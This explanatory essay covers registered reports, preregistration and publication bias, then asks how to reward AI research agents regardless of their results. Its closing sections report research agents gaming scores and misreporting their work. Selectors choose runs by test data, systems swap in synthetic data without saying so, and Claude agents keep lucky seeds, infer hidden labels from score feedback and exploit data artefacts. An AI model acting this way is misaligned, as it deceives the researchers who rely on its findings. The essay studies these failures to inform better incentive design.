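# Results-blind review and rewarding research agents regardless of the results they obtain

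## How results-blind review works and what it is meant to cure

In results-blind review, the people who decide on a study judge its question and method without knowing what it found, and their decision stands whatever the results are. The best-known form is the registered report, a journal article whose question and method reviewers examine and accept before the results exist. Mainstream psychology journals introduced it in 2013, and a few hundred journals now offer it. Its inventors designed it for human scientists, whose careers depend on what they can publish. AI systems that carry out research also work under rewards of a kind, and their developers must decide whether to reward the finding or the work that led to it.

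### Why paying for positive results distorts research

A positive result supports the hypothesis that the study set out to test. A null result does not, and it is ambiguous: the effect may not exist, or the study may have been too small or too noisy to detect it. Journals tend to prefer positive results, a preference known as publication bias. Chambers and Tzavella (2022), in *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*, describe the bind this creates for researchers, which they call the results paradox. Scientists learn early to keep their hands off the results. They then learn from prestigious journals, funders and evaluation committees that success means a steady supply of clear, novel, positive ones. (Chambers, a psychologist at Cardiff University, is one of the founders of the registered report, so this is an advocate's diagnosis, though few people who study the problem dispute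 it.)

A researcher who expects journals to reject a null result has little reason to write it up, so it goes unpublished, and readers of the literature see the successes but can't count the failures. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, add that the published effects are also too large. Suppose the true effect is 1 unit and a small study measures it with a standard error of 1 unit. The estimate has to reach about 1.96 units to pass the usual significance test, so every significant result in the right direction is about double the true effect or more.

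The second consequence is p-hacking, which means trying several analyses and reporting those that give a statistically significant result. A researcher can drop some participants, add a control variable, split the sample by age, or measure the outcome a different way, and each choice may look reasonable taken alone. How much this matters is a matter of simple arithmetic. A significance test yields a p-value, the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if no effect existed, and by convention a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. On pure noise, then, a single test gives a false positive 5% of the time and no positive 95% of the time. For 20 independent analyses of pure noise:

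P(at least one positive) = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

If there is no real effect, a researcher who runs twenty independent analyses at the 5% significance level has about a 64% chance of at least one false positive. Five analyses already give a 23% chance, and with fourteen a false positive is more likely than not. Twenty analyses of one dataset usually overlap, which lowers the figure, but a researcher can also run more than twenty, which raises it.

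The same calculation applies to the file-drawer problem. If twenty laboratories each run one honest test of the same false hypothesis, and journals print only positive results, there is again a 64% chance that the literature will contain at least one paper supporting the hypothesis. It will contain none against it, even though nobody p-hacked.

The third distortion is HARKing, short for hypothesizing after the results are known. The researcher finds a pattern in the data and writes the paper as if theory had predicted it. The hypothesis could not have failed this test, because it came from the same data. Nosek and Lakens (2014) write in *Registered Reports* that p-values lose their meaning in exploratory analysis because the false-positive rate has risen by an unknown amount. They object to presenting exploration as a test, not to exploration itself.

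Scientists can do all of this in good faith. A scientist who tries a fourth way of handling outliers may sincerely believe it is the best one, and this is easier to believe when it leads to a publication. That is why the reformers tried to change the incentive as well as the conduct.

### A registered report from start to finish

The remedy splits peer review into two stages. Reviewers assess the plan before the study is run in Stage 1, and the finished paper in Stage 2. PCI Registered Reports, a platform that reviews registered reports independently of any journal, has the most explicit rules, and a number of journals accept its verdicts without further review. To see how the rules work, suppose a team wants to know whether a short nap improves people's memory for word lists.

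At Stage 1 the team submits its introduction, hypotheses, procedures and analysis plan, with any pilot data. Reviewers first ask whether the question is scientifically valid and precise enough to answer, and whether the hypotheses follow from it. A hypothesis is optional, since a team may propose only to measure something. Reviewers then assess the method, especially its statistical power, the probability that the study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Chambers and Tzavella mention 90% as a typical journal minimum. The team has to justify the effect size it plans for, and PCI Registered Reports tells teams to use the lowest available or meaningful estimate, because publication bias has inflated published estimates. If the nap team wants to conclude from a null result that naps do *not* help, it has to plan an equivalence test, a Bayesian analysis or another method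 that can support the absence of an effect, because an ordinary significance test can't.

The plan must also be detailed enough for another laboratory to repeat the study and for reviewers to see that no undisclosed choices remain. For studies that test hypotheses, PCI Registered Reports requires a table linking each question to its hypothesis, sample and test, and to the interpretation planned for each possible outcome. The team therefore commits in advance to how it will interpret a null result.

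Finally, reviewers look for what the rules call outcome-neutral conditions, which are quality checks that show whether the data could have answered the question. They are fixed beforehand and don't depend on the main hypothesis. If every participant in the nap study recalls every word, for example, scores have hit a ceiling and the study can't detect an effect. A study can also include a positive control, an effect that should appear if the apparatus works. The platform's guide gives the example of a 1993 study that used the Galileo spacecraft to look for signs of life on Earth.

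Journals disagree about whether the importance of a research question should count. *PLOS Biology* and *Nature Human Behaviour* assess the question's importance, *Cortex* and *Royal Society Open Science* assess only its validity, and PCI Registered Reports excludes judgments of importance and novelty. All these policies can be results-blind if selection happens at Stage 1.

If the journal approves the revised plan, it grants in-principle acceptance, a promise to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the authors follow the plan and interpret the results in line with the evidence. The authors or the platform then deposit the plan in a public repository, sometimes under a temporary embargo, and the team collects its data only after that. If the authors need to depart from the plan, for example because the sleep laboratory changes its equipment, they must ask the editor before data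 collection ends. Editors can approve small changes, which the paper must disclose. For larger changes, the authors must return the plan to Stage 1.

Some journals refuse proposals to analyse data that already exist, such as a national survey or a public archive. PCI Registered Reports considers them, and grades proposals on a scale from Level 6, where no data exist yet, through Level 5, where the authors can prove that they have had no access to the data, down to Level 1, where they have seen the key variables but have not run the planned analyses. From Level 4 down, the grade depends on the authors' own account of what they have seen. At the lowest two levels they usually also have to adopt a safeguard, such as a stricter significance threshold or an analyst who works blind. Authors who already know the results of the planned analyses are not eligible.

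At Stage 2 the team submits the whole paper. The introduction and hypotheses must match the approved version apart from tense and corrected errors, with every change marked. The team must report every registered analysis, which blocks outcome switching, the undisclosed replacement or reordering of planned outcomes. Extra analyses are welcome under a separate heading. Reviewers check compliance, look at the quality checks and ask whether the conclusions follow from the evidence. They may not reopen the theory or the method. If a reviewer spots a design flaw that everyone missed at Stage 1, the team usually adds a paragraph on limitations.

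*Registered Reports*, the page where the American non-profit Center for Open Science sets minimum standards for the format, allows a journal to revoke acceptance on only three grounds: failures of quality assurance, failure to follow through on the registered protocol, and problems of clarity or style that the authors cannot resolve. The first ground means that acceptance is not entirely blind to the data, since a paper can be rejected if a positive control fails. The format allows this because the check was fixed in advance and has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true.

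Rejections at this point are rare. Chambers and Tzavella report a Stage 2 rejection rate of zero at the three journals where Chambers handled registered reports. This could be because authors follow their plans or because editors are reluctant to break a promise. Editors sometimes enforce the plan without rejecting the paper. In the first special issue of registered reports, two teams fell far short of their planned samples, and the editors, Nosek and Lakens, made them collect more data before accepting the papers.

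Authors who dislike a null result could also withdraw the paper and leave the study unpublished, so PCI Registered Reports publicly marks the withdrawal, states the reason and lifts any embargo on the study plan. It counts authors as having withdrawn if they miss their deadline by six months and stop answering enquiries.

The procedure is also meant to curb bias among reviewers. Reviewers who dislike a finding can nearly always find some fault with the method, which Nosek and Lakens call CARKing, or critiquing after the results are known. When reviewers see only the design, they have to say what a fair test would be before they know whose views the results will contradict.

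### Preregistration, trial registration and masked results

Preregistration means recording hypotheses, methods or analyses before a study is done, with or without review. In its simplest form, the researcher uploads a time-stamped, read-only plan to a repository. Nobody has to approve the plan, and no journal commits to publishing the results. Preregistration makes p-hacking and HARKing easier to catch if someone compares the plan with the paper, but it doesn't change which results are rewarded, because a researcher who gets a null result still has to find a journal that will publish it.

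Clinical trial registration developed separately from results-blind review, mainly to record which trials exist. Medical researchers set up the first registries in the 1960s to help recruit patients, and from the mid-1980s used them to counter the non-publication of null results, according to *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019). A 1997 US law made registration compulsory for some trials, the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and by 2005 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors required registration as a condition of publication. Pick and colleagues note that these registries put more weight on keeping a record of every study than on fixing the analysis in advance. Registration makes a trial with a null result visible but does not guarantee that a journal will publish it.

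In a third practice, reviewers and editors assess a finished study without seeing its results until they have decided whether to accept it. Chambers and Tzavella use the name "results-blind review" only for this variant, which is confusing because registered reports are results-blind too. They count at least 13 journals that offer it, mostly in psychology and management. It spares authors the months of waiting for Stage 1 approval and prevents the journal from favoring certain results. But the authors have already seen their data and may have p-hacked before submitting, and reviewers can't improve the design because the study is already finished.

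One variant of the registered report, the "programmatic" report, lets one approved plan yield several papers, with the boundaries between them fixed at Stage 1 so that authors cannot divide up the findings later. Under another variant, the "accountable replications" policy, *Royal Society Open Science* commits to publishing methodologically sound replications of studies it has published, whatever their results.

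### From parapsychology to *Nature*

In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal suggested judging research on its procedures alone. Others repeated the proposal over the next two decades without persuading mainstream journals. The first journal to act on it was the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which Martin Johnson, professor of parapsychology at Utrecht, founded with his colleague Sybo Schouten. In his inaugural lecture of 1974, Johnson had argued that an experimenter should write the paper first, leaving out only the data and their interpretation, and should not start the experiment until an editor had promised to publish the paper "regardless of the outcome of the experiment". The journal printed a formal policy to this effect from 1976.

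Parapsychologists had good reason to adopt this kind of review early, since critics were already scrutinizing their statistics. Wiseman and colleagues, who rediscovered this history, found 25 registered papers in the journal up to 1993, with a markedly lower share of significant results than its ordinary papers. The scheme lacked much of the modern procedure, including a second round of review and a log of withdrawn studies. The editors apparently did not keep the original plans, so nobody can now check whether authors followed them.

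Parapsychology also had a part in the revival. In 2011 a leading psychology journal published nine experiments by Daryl Bem that seemed to show psychic ability, and critics pointed out that the faults they found in his work were common in the rest of psychology. In *The registered reports revolution*, Chambers (2019) recalls learning on 12 November 2012 that the publisher of the neuroscience journal *Cortex* had approved the new article type. *Cortex*, *Perspectives on Psychological Science* and *Social Psychology* all launched it in 2013. Nosek and Lakens, who edited a special issue of *Social Psychology*, received 36 preliminary proposals and accepted 14, plus one replication that they solicited.

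Journals adopted the format faster than authors did. Hardwicke and Ioannidis (2018), in *Mapping the Universe of Registered Reports*, counted 91 adopting journals in February 2018 and also 91 completed reports. Chambers and Tzavella later counted 295 journals and 483 completed reports. Those reports had appeared in only 81 of the journals, so nearly three quarters of the adopters had yet to publish one. *Registered report adoption in academic journals* found 278 journals offering the format as a regular option in July 2023, still a tiny portion of all academic journals. The Center for Open Science counts "over 300", including one-off special issues. These counts follow different rules, but they suggest that the rapid growth in adopting journals ended some years ago.

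The number of researchers who use the format today is less clear. Armstrong and Rothman (2025), in *Limited Evidence on Current Uptake of Registered Reports*, looked for evidence on this in the psychology literature and found little. The largest recent change came in June 2026, when *Nature* opened registered reports to every discipline it covers. It had previously limited them to cognitive neuroscience and the behavioural and social sciences. According to Springer Nature's *Nature expands Registered Reports across all disciplines* (2026), the journal took mostly confirmatory studies before and will now also consider large-scale data collection and comparisons of methods.

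### Research agents, and where a reward can reach them

A research agent is an AI system that carries out research steps such as proposing ideas, running experiments and writing up results with little human help. It typically consists of a large language model and software that lets the model search the literature, write and run code, and read the output. An agent has no career to protect, but people still reward it by scoring what it produces and acting on the scores. They can do this at four points.

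The earliest is training. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The score may be an execution reward, based on how well an idea performs when the experiment is run, or a rubric reward, for which a grader, usually another language model, checks a text against a list of criteria. An execution reward directly rewards results. If the score is the improvement over a baseline, a careful study that finds no improvement gets no reward, while a lucky or overfitted gain gets a large one. A rubric reward favours positive results only if the criteria or the grader do. Both kinds of reward affect agents more directly than rewards affect human researchers, because they change an agent's behaviour whether or not it has any notion of being rewarded.

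Selection among runs leaves the model itself unchanged. An operator starts the same agent twenty times and keeps the run with the best outcome. If each run makes one honest test of a worthless idea at the 5% level, the operator will get at least one positive result about 64% of the time, as calculated above. No single run contains p-hacking, so even a close inspection of the surviving report would find nothing wrong. The operator leaves the other nineteen runs unreported, and they cost far less to produce than nineteen human studies.

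Benchmark scores can shape research agents even if nobody trains on the benchmark directly. A benchmark is a standard set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare agents and decide which version to release or build on. If the rule counts improvements achieved, developers select the versions that report more improvements and carry their design into the next generation.

The last point is the acceptance of papers, when an agent's manuscript goes to a journal, a conference or an automated reviewer. The registered report applies as it stands only at this point. A journal can promise to publish an agent's study whatever it finds, but that promise does not correct a training score that rewarded gains, or stop an operator from quietly running a plan twenty times before submitting it. A results-independent reward is one that would be the same whatever outcome the same question,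 plan and conduct had produced. It has to hold at all four points, because an agent's builders can reward the result at any of them.

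## What happened to positive findings when results stopped counting

Journals commit to publishing registered reports before seeing the results, so if journals' preference for positive results distorts the literature, registered reports should contain positive results less often than ordinary papers. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology, published up to November 2018, with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

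With only 71 papers, the underlying figure could plausibly be anywhere between about 32% and 56%, but sampling error can't explain the 52-point gap. It is harder to say how many positive results an unbiased literature should contain, and whether the promise to publish caused the difference.

### The positive share that honest research would produce

A study of a true hypothesis gives a positive result with a probability equal to its power. A study of a false hypothesis does so 5% of the time, at the conventional significance threshold. So if researchers run one planned test each and publish every result:

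positive share = (share of true hypotheses × power) + (share of false hypotheses × 5%)

Take 90% power, a typical minimum for registered reports, and write t for the share of true hypotheses. The 44% in the registered reports then gives:

0.44 = 0.90t + 0.05(1 − t)

0.39 = 0.85t

t ≈ 0.46

We would therefore expect a positive share of 44% if a little under half of the hypotheses were true, which seems a reasonable proportion for people testing ideas they are unsure of. The same calculation for the ordinary papers gives t = 0.91 / 0.85 ≈ 1.07, so 107% of the hypotheses would have to be true, which is impossible. Even if every hypothesis were true, one study in ten would miss its effect and the positive share would be 90%.

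Ordinary psychology studies also have much less than 90% power. Stanley and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 12,000 effect sizes in psychology and put median power at about 36%. Lower power makes the 96% harder still to explain:

| Power of each study | Highest honest positive share | Positive share if 46% of hypotheses are true | Share of true hypotheses needed for 44% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
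| 90% | 90% | 44% | 46% |
| 80% | 80% | 39% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 26% | 87% |
| 36% | 36% | 19% | out of reach |

If registered reports and ordinary papers tested equally good hypotheses and reported them honestly, registered reports should have a higher proportion of positive results, because they have more statistical power. Their proportion is less than half as high. Scheel and her colleagues counted partial support as support, and a paper with several studies has several chances to find some, so the highest rate that honest reporting could produce on their measure is somewhat above the 36% in the table. It is hard to see how this would raise it to 96%.

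The 46% is less trustworthy than the ceiling because the formula assumes that each effect is either zero or as large as the study planned for. Real effects come in all sizes, and a study designed to detect a moderate effect will miss most of the tiny ones. It is safer to read the 46% as the share of hypotheses with effects about as large as the studies were designed to detect.

We also can't tell from an excess of positive results how many of them are false. Suppose 46% of hypotheses are true, every study has 90% power, and journals reject all null results but nobody p-hacks. Every published result is then positive, and only about 6% are false, the same share of positive results that would be false if journals published everything. Low power and p-hacking would raise that share.

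*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Zwaan, Nosek, Errington and colleagues, 2026) retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. Reviewers approved the replication plans in advance, and the median replication had 99.6% power to detect the original effect size. Only 151 claims (55.1%) replicated. Taken at face value, this means about 47% of the claims were false, since a replication with that much power would almost never miss a true effect.

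But the power calculation used the original effect sizes, which publication bias inflates. When the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies in *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science*, the effects averaged half their original size, and 36% of the replications were significant, compared with 97% of the originals. A replication can easily miss an effect that is real but much smaller than first reported. Replication Index's blog post *Estimating the False Positive Risk in Psychological Science* (2021) argues that at most a quarter of psychology's significant results are false positives. A quarter is compatible with the 55.1% if the replications had, on average, about 72% power against the true effects. According to the post, false positives are uncommon mainly because an effect of exactly zero is uncommon, so a significant result often establishes little more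 than that some effect exists.

### Published effects shrink as well

Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, compared 900 effects drawn at random from 90 psychology journals, with papers going back to 1912, with all 93 preregistered studies they could find. They converted whatever they could to a correlation coefficient, r, which, ignoring its sign, runs from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median was 0.36 without preregistration and 0.16 with it. The share of significant results was 79% without preregistration and 64% with it.

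This difference changes how many participants a study needs. A team that assumes the literature's correlation of 0.36 and wants 90% power will recruit about 77 people. If the real correlation is 0.16, the team needs about 406, and with 77 it has only a 28% chance of detecting the effect.

But the two groups also differ in other ways. Replications make up 55% of the preregistered studies. Experiments make up 47%, against 20% of the ordinary studies. The preregistered studies also more often compare separate groups of people instead of measuring the same people repeatedly, and comparisons between groups tend to show smaller effects. Most of the shrinkage is in studies that compare groups, where the median falls from 0.34 to 0.12. In studies that measure the same people repeatedly, it falls only from 0.38 to 0.31. If the preregistered studies had the same mix of designs as the ordinary ones,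 their mean correlation would be roughly 0.26 instead of 0.21, still well below the ordinary studies' 0.40.

Only 16 of the 93 studies described themselves as registered reports, so this is mostly evidence about preregistration.

### The same journals in the same years

Scheel and her colleagues found their ordinary papers by searching for phrases such as "test the hypothesis", and only three journals in their dataset published both kinds of paper. Journals that offer registered reports may be stricter with all their authors, so differences between journals may explain some of the gap. To address this, O'Mahony (2023) matched each of 170 registered reports in psychology and health research with two ordinary papers in her doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*. The ordinary papers came from the same journal and period and were as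 close as possible in topic, design and population. She coded every hypothesis in each paper instead of only the first. After she dropped the papers that stated no hypothesis, 140 registered reports and 241 ordinary papers remained.

On average, the results fully or partly supported 46% of the hypotheses in a registered report and 78% of those in an ordinary paper. Counting only full support, the figures were 35% and 62%. The gap in full or partial support is still large, but it is 32 points instead of 52, almost entirely because the rate for ordinary papers is lower. Matching may explain part of this. Counting every hypothesis instead of only the first probably explains some of it too, because authors who write a paper after seeing the results can put the successful hypothesis first.

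Both O'Mahony and Scheel's team knew which papers were registered reports when they coded them. O'Mahony did not preregister her analysis, because the coding rules changed as she went along, and she worked at Cardiff, where Chambers is based. These limitations don't make a 32-point gap look like an artefact, but an independent repeat with blind coding would be welcome.

### A field where most hypotheses are probably false

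Martin Johnson's parapsychology journal allows a different check, because most scientists think psychic ability does not exist. If they are right, the share of true hypotheses is zero, so the first half of the formula is also zero and honest research should produce 5% positive results.

Wiseman and colleagues examined the experiments the journal published in the years when it registered studies. An assistant removed the front pages, which showed whether a paper was registered, and shuffled the papers. Two of the researchers then coded the results blind. In the registered papers, 11 of 131 tests were significant (8.4%), compared with 66 of 232 (28.4%) in the ordinary papers. Chance alone would produce about 7 significant results in the registered papers and 12 in the ordinary ones.

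The registered figure has a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 16.8%, so it is compatible with a field with no real effects. But a reader who trusted the ordinary papers and put their figure of 28.4% into the formula at 90% power would conclude that more than a quarter of the hypotheses about psychic ability were true.

Wiseman and his colleagues checked two other explanations for the difference, and neither accounted for it. Experiments on extrasensory perception might succeed more often than experiments on moving objects by thought, or the registered papers might come mostly from later years, when research was more careful. They still call the evidence circumstantial, because authors chose whether to register and the two groups may have differed in quality.

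### Authors choose the format

The same objection applies to every comparison so far, because researchers chose whether to use registered reports, and those who did may have tested different hypotheses from those who didn't.

Researchers often replicate a finding because they doubt it, and early registered reports included many replications. O'Mahony notes that the share of positive results in Scheel's registered reports is 43% or 50%, depending on whether replications are counted, so replications explain at most a few points of the gap.

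The possibility that registered reports test riskier hypotheses is harder to rule out. Researchers with an unlikely hypothesis have good reason to secure acceptance first, while those confident of a positive result have little reason to wait months for Stage 1 approval. Applied to O'Mahony's average positive rates of 46% and 78%, the formula implies that, at 90% power, 48% of the hypotheses in registered reports were true, against 86% in ordinary papers in the same journals. If only full support counts as positive, the implied shares are 35% and 67%. Sorting on that scale is conceivable, but the explanation also requires the ordinary papers to have 90% power and no p-hacking. At the 36% power typical of psychology, no amount of sorting could produce the ordinary papers' positive rate of 78%, or 62% with full support only.

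So self-selection probably explains some of the gap between the two formats, but it can't explain why ordinary papers report so many successes. The policy may also cause some of the self-selection. If guaranteed publication leads people to test ideas they would otherwise have avoided, the positive share falls because the questions changed, even if no one becomes more honest. Advocates of registered reports would welcome that too, but it is a different benefit from less p-hacking, and we can't tell the two apart from the positive share alone.

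### Preregistration without a promise to publish

Preregistration fixes a study's plan but comes with no promise of publication, so a comparison that excludes registered reports isolates the effect of fixing the plan.

Researchers compared 193 psychology studies that had earned a prize or a journal's badge for preregistration with studies that were not preregistered, pairing each with a paper from the same year that cited much of the same literature. The share of positive results was 69% in the preregistered studies and 68% in the others. The average effect was somewhat smaller with preregistration (a correlation of 0.29 against 0.36), but the difference was not statistically significant. The preregistered studies were better planned, however, with 55% basing their sample size on a power analysis, against 23% of the others. Their median sample was 216 people, against 116.

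This null result has two weaknesses. For the preregistered studies, the researchers counted the results that matched a registered hypothesis, while for the others they counted nearly every result that was not a check or an exploration. Ordinary papers contain many minor results that nobody needed to be positive, so counting these probably lowered those papers' share of positive results and hid part of any difference. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 99% interval of roughly 55% to 79% for the preregistered studies, which is consistent with a moderate benefit but not with a drop to 44%.

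The 23-point gap between this 69% and the 46% that O'Mahony found in registered reports can't be attributed to blind acceptance, because the coding rules differ too much. Estimates of the positive share in ordinary psychology papers run from a little over 60% to 96% depending on what the coder counts, and the share also varies by field. *The Uptake of Preregistration, and Its Impact on the Proportion of Supported Hypotheses, in Sports Science* covers 2,006 articles, only 10% of them preregistered, and reports that the results supported the hypothesis in 55.5% of the articles that stated one. Gaps within one study are therefore much better evidence of the effect of blind acceptance than gaps between studies.

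Within studies, registered reports show a large drop in positive findings, while preregistration alone shows a smaller drop or none. A simple explanation is that journals award preregistration badges only to papers they publish, so a preregistered study that editors rejected for its null result never enters the comparison. Preregistration can also fail because authors depart from their plans and nobody checks. Schäfer and Schwarz had a few studies of each kind in one sample, and the registered reports had slightly smaller effects (a mean correlation of 0.18 against 0.22). With only 16 registered reports, that difference could easily be chance.

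In a proper test, researchers would preregister plans that had all passed the same review. An editor would promise to publish a random half of them, and the researchers would follow every study to the end, published or not. None of the comparisons here did this, so the case for blind acceptance over preregistration rests on a plausible mechanism and a consistent pattern in observational data.

### Trial registration in medicine

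Positive findings became rarer after 2000 in large cardiovascular trials supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, even though no journal had promised to publish the trials whatever they found. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, identified every large trial of a drug or dietary supplement for cardiovascular disease that the institute supported between 1970 and 2012. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, when the public registry opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published later, two (8%) did.

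Registration could have this effect in a different way. Unpublished null results were probably never the main problem, because a trial that costs the government more than $500,000 a year is hard to leave unreported. But researchers could choose the most important outcome after seeing the results, and a public record of the primary outcome removes that freedom.

This is a before-and-after comparison of 55 trials, though, and much else changed in cardiology over four decades. Patients in later trials already received better treatment, so a new drug had less left to improve. Large trials also tend to disappoint for reasons unrelated to registration. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* examines 120 very large trials across medicine, of which 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. The very large trials tended to be less favourable than the smaller trials that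 preceded them, and smaller trials published afterwards were less favourable than those published before. A fall in positive results is thus common once a treatment has been tested thoroughly, and it is hard to say how much registration contributed to the drop from 57% to 8%.

Comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same period avoids confounding by changes over time, but such comparisons disagree. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* examined trials in journals with a registration policy and found that 31 of 35 unregistered trials (89%) reported favourable findings, compared with 251 of 390 registered ones (64%). This difference resembles the psychology results, but the 35 unregistered trials are unusual because they ignored a well-known rule, and their authors may have been careless in other ways.

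*Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin?* examines 169 acupuncture trials and shows that significant results were almost equally common in registered trials (52.7%) and unregistered ones (55.9%). Trials registered in advance had significant results slightly more often than the rest (57.8% against 51.4%). Both differences are within the range of chance.

Medical journals may also be more willing than psychology journals to publish a null result from a good trial. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* covers 35 fertility trials from four of the most prestigious medical journals, and 25 of the trials (71%) had a null primary outcome. There is less bias for a fixed plan to correct where editors already accept null results, and the plan may do more good there than in a field where authors need a positive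 result to get published.

A developer can easily make a research agent deposit its hypotheses and planned analysis before every run and still score it by the improvement it reports. This is preregistration without the promise to publish whatever the result, and the evidence from psychology gives little reason to expect it to reduce the surplus of positive findings on its own.

### Quality, novelty and citations

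A low share of positive findings would not be an improvement if the studies were dull or badly run. Soderberg and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review psychology and neuroscience papers, comparing 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. According to *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, the reviewers rated the papers on 19 criteria, eight before learning the results, seven after learning them, and four after finishing the paper. Registered reports scored much higher on the rigour of their methods and analysis and on overall quality. Ratings of novelty and creativity did not differ, and ordinary papers did not score higher on any criterion.

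Careful researchers may prefer registered reports, and that preference would produce the same ratings even if the format had no effect. The pairing partly addresses this, since half the pairs shared a first or corresponding author or came from the same journal. But an author may still choose registered reports for a more careful study because the format demands care.

O'Mahony also found more open data and code in registered reports. In a small side study of 12 papers of each kind, she saw some signs of HARKing in the ordinary papers and none in the registered reports. Stage 1 reviewers are supposed to insist on precise hypotheses, yet the share of hypotheses she could clearly identify was practically the same in both formats (69% and 68%). She suggests that HARKing may have raised the share in ordinary papers, because it is easy to state a precise prediction once the results are known.

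She found no clear difference in how often other researchers cited the two kinds of paper. Within each kind, however, papers with more supported hypotheses were cited more often, so researchers still gain from a positive result even when a registered report protects them from an editor who wants one.

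## What research agents do when the result is rewarded

Research agents have distorted results when they had a score to raise, in some experiments in most runs. The cause varies. The software around the model may select the most flattering run, or the model may produce a flattering result itself, sometimes because the prompt pushed it to. Developers would need a different remedy for each cause. Researchers found much less distortion in two long projects where the agent had an open question to answer and no single number to improve.

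### Software that picks the best-looking run

Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into three parts. They train on the first, use the second (the validation data) to choose between versions of a model, and keep the third (the test data) for one final measurement. Choosing by test score instead is a form of p-hacking, because the winner's score is then partly luck and the researchers have no fresh data left to check it.

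In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a project from idea to finished paper. Each system generates several candidate experiments, and a language model judges which one to develop or report. The researchers invented a task, classifying strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models could not have seen it in training.

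From each of 20 projects they took five candidates that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then made a copy in which they reversed only the test scores, so that the best candidate on validation data now had the worst test score. A selector that ignored test scores would choose the same candidates from both sets. Each system made 200 selections from each set:

| Candidate's rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, real test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, real test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
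|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst candidate when the test scores were real, but chose it about half the time when they were reversed. Agent Laboratory shifted less and still picked the best candidate more often than any other.

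The reversed sets are a little unfair to the selectors. A candidate that does very well on validation data and terribly on test data looks like it has a bug, and a careful human would hesitate over it too. But the human should then look for the bug rather than report a candidate that did badly on everything except the test data.

The experiment also doesn't measure how much this inflates results in real papers. As a rough guide, if five equally good candidates each have a true accuracy of 50% and are tested on 10,000 items, as in this experiment, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.5 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the highest of the five scores will be about 0.6 points too high on average. With 100 candidates and 500 test items, the figure is about 5.6 points. The inflation therefore depends mostly on how many candidates a system tries and how small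 the test is.

This can happen even if the model has no tendency to cheat. The designers gave the selector access to the test scores, and could fix the problem by hiding them. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system trained on test data or deliberately reported whichever metric made its results look best, but both sometimes replaced the supplied data with a smaller or synthetic set without saying so in the paper.

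Hiding the results would not fix every problem the researchers found. When they asked The AI Scientist v2 to choose among 20 benchmarks, it picked from the easiest group 18% of the time. When they also showed it the best known score on each benchmark, that share rose to 47%. The agent makes this choice before it has any results, so only someone who reviews the plan could catch the problem.

### Agents with a score to climb

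In 2026 a team at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, gave agents a research problem with a numerical score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked them to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered:

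score = (student's accuracy − weak teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak teacher's accuracy)

For example, if the weak teacher reaches 60% and the strong model would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 75% scores 0.75. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents working in parallel reached 0.97 in five days.

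The team had tried to make the score hard to game by removing the correct labels from the agents' environment and requiring the agents to send their predictions to a remote service that returned a score. The agents still gamed it by training with many random seeds and keeping the luckiest, inferring some hidden labels from changes in the score, and using accidental patterns in the data to get answers without solving the problem. None of the researchers had predicted these methods.

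Wen and colleagues found that limiting how often an agent can submit curbed gaming only when the limit was very strict, such as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Such a limit is similar to a registered plan, which limits how many analyses a researcher can report. Under any limit loose enough to be practical, the agents rationed their submissions and gamed the score in the same ways.

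Still, the score of 0.97 partly reflected a real finding, though it overstated how widely the agents' ideas would apply. The agents earned it on the dataset that had proved hardest to game. The best idea also worked when the team tried it on new maths and coding data, while a second idea worked on maths but failed on code. A third test, on Anthropic's production systems, showed an improvement of 0.5 points, which was within the noise, but the team suspects that its own adaptation of the idea caused the weak result.

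The team does not report training the agents on this score. The agents saw it only as feedback while they worked, so an agent can game a score it was never trained on.

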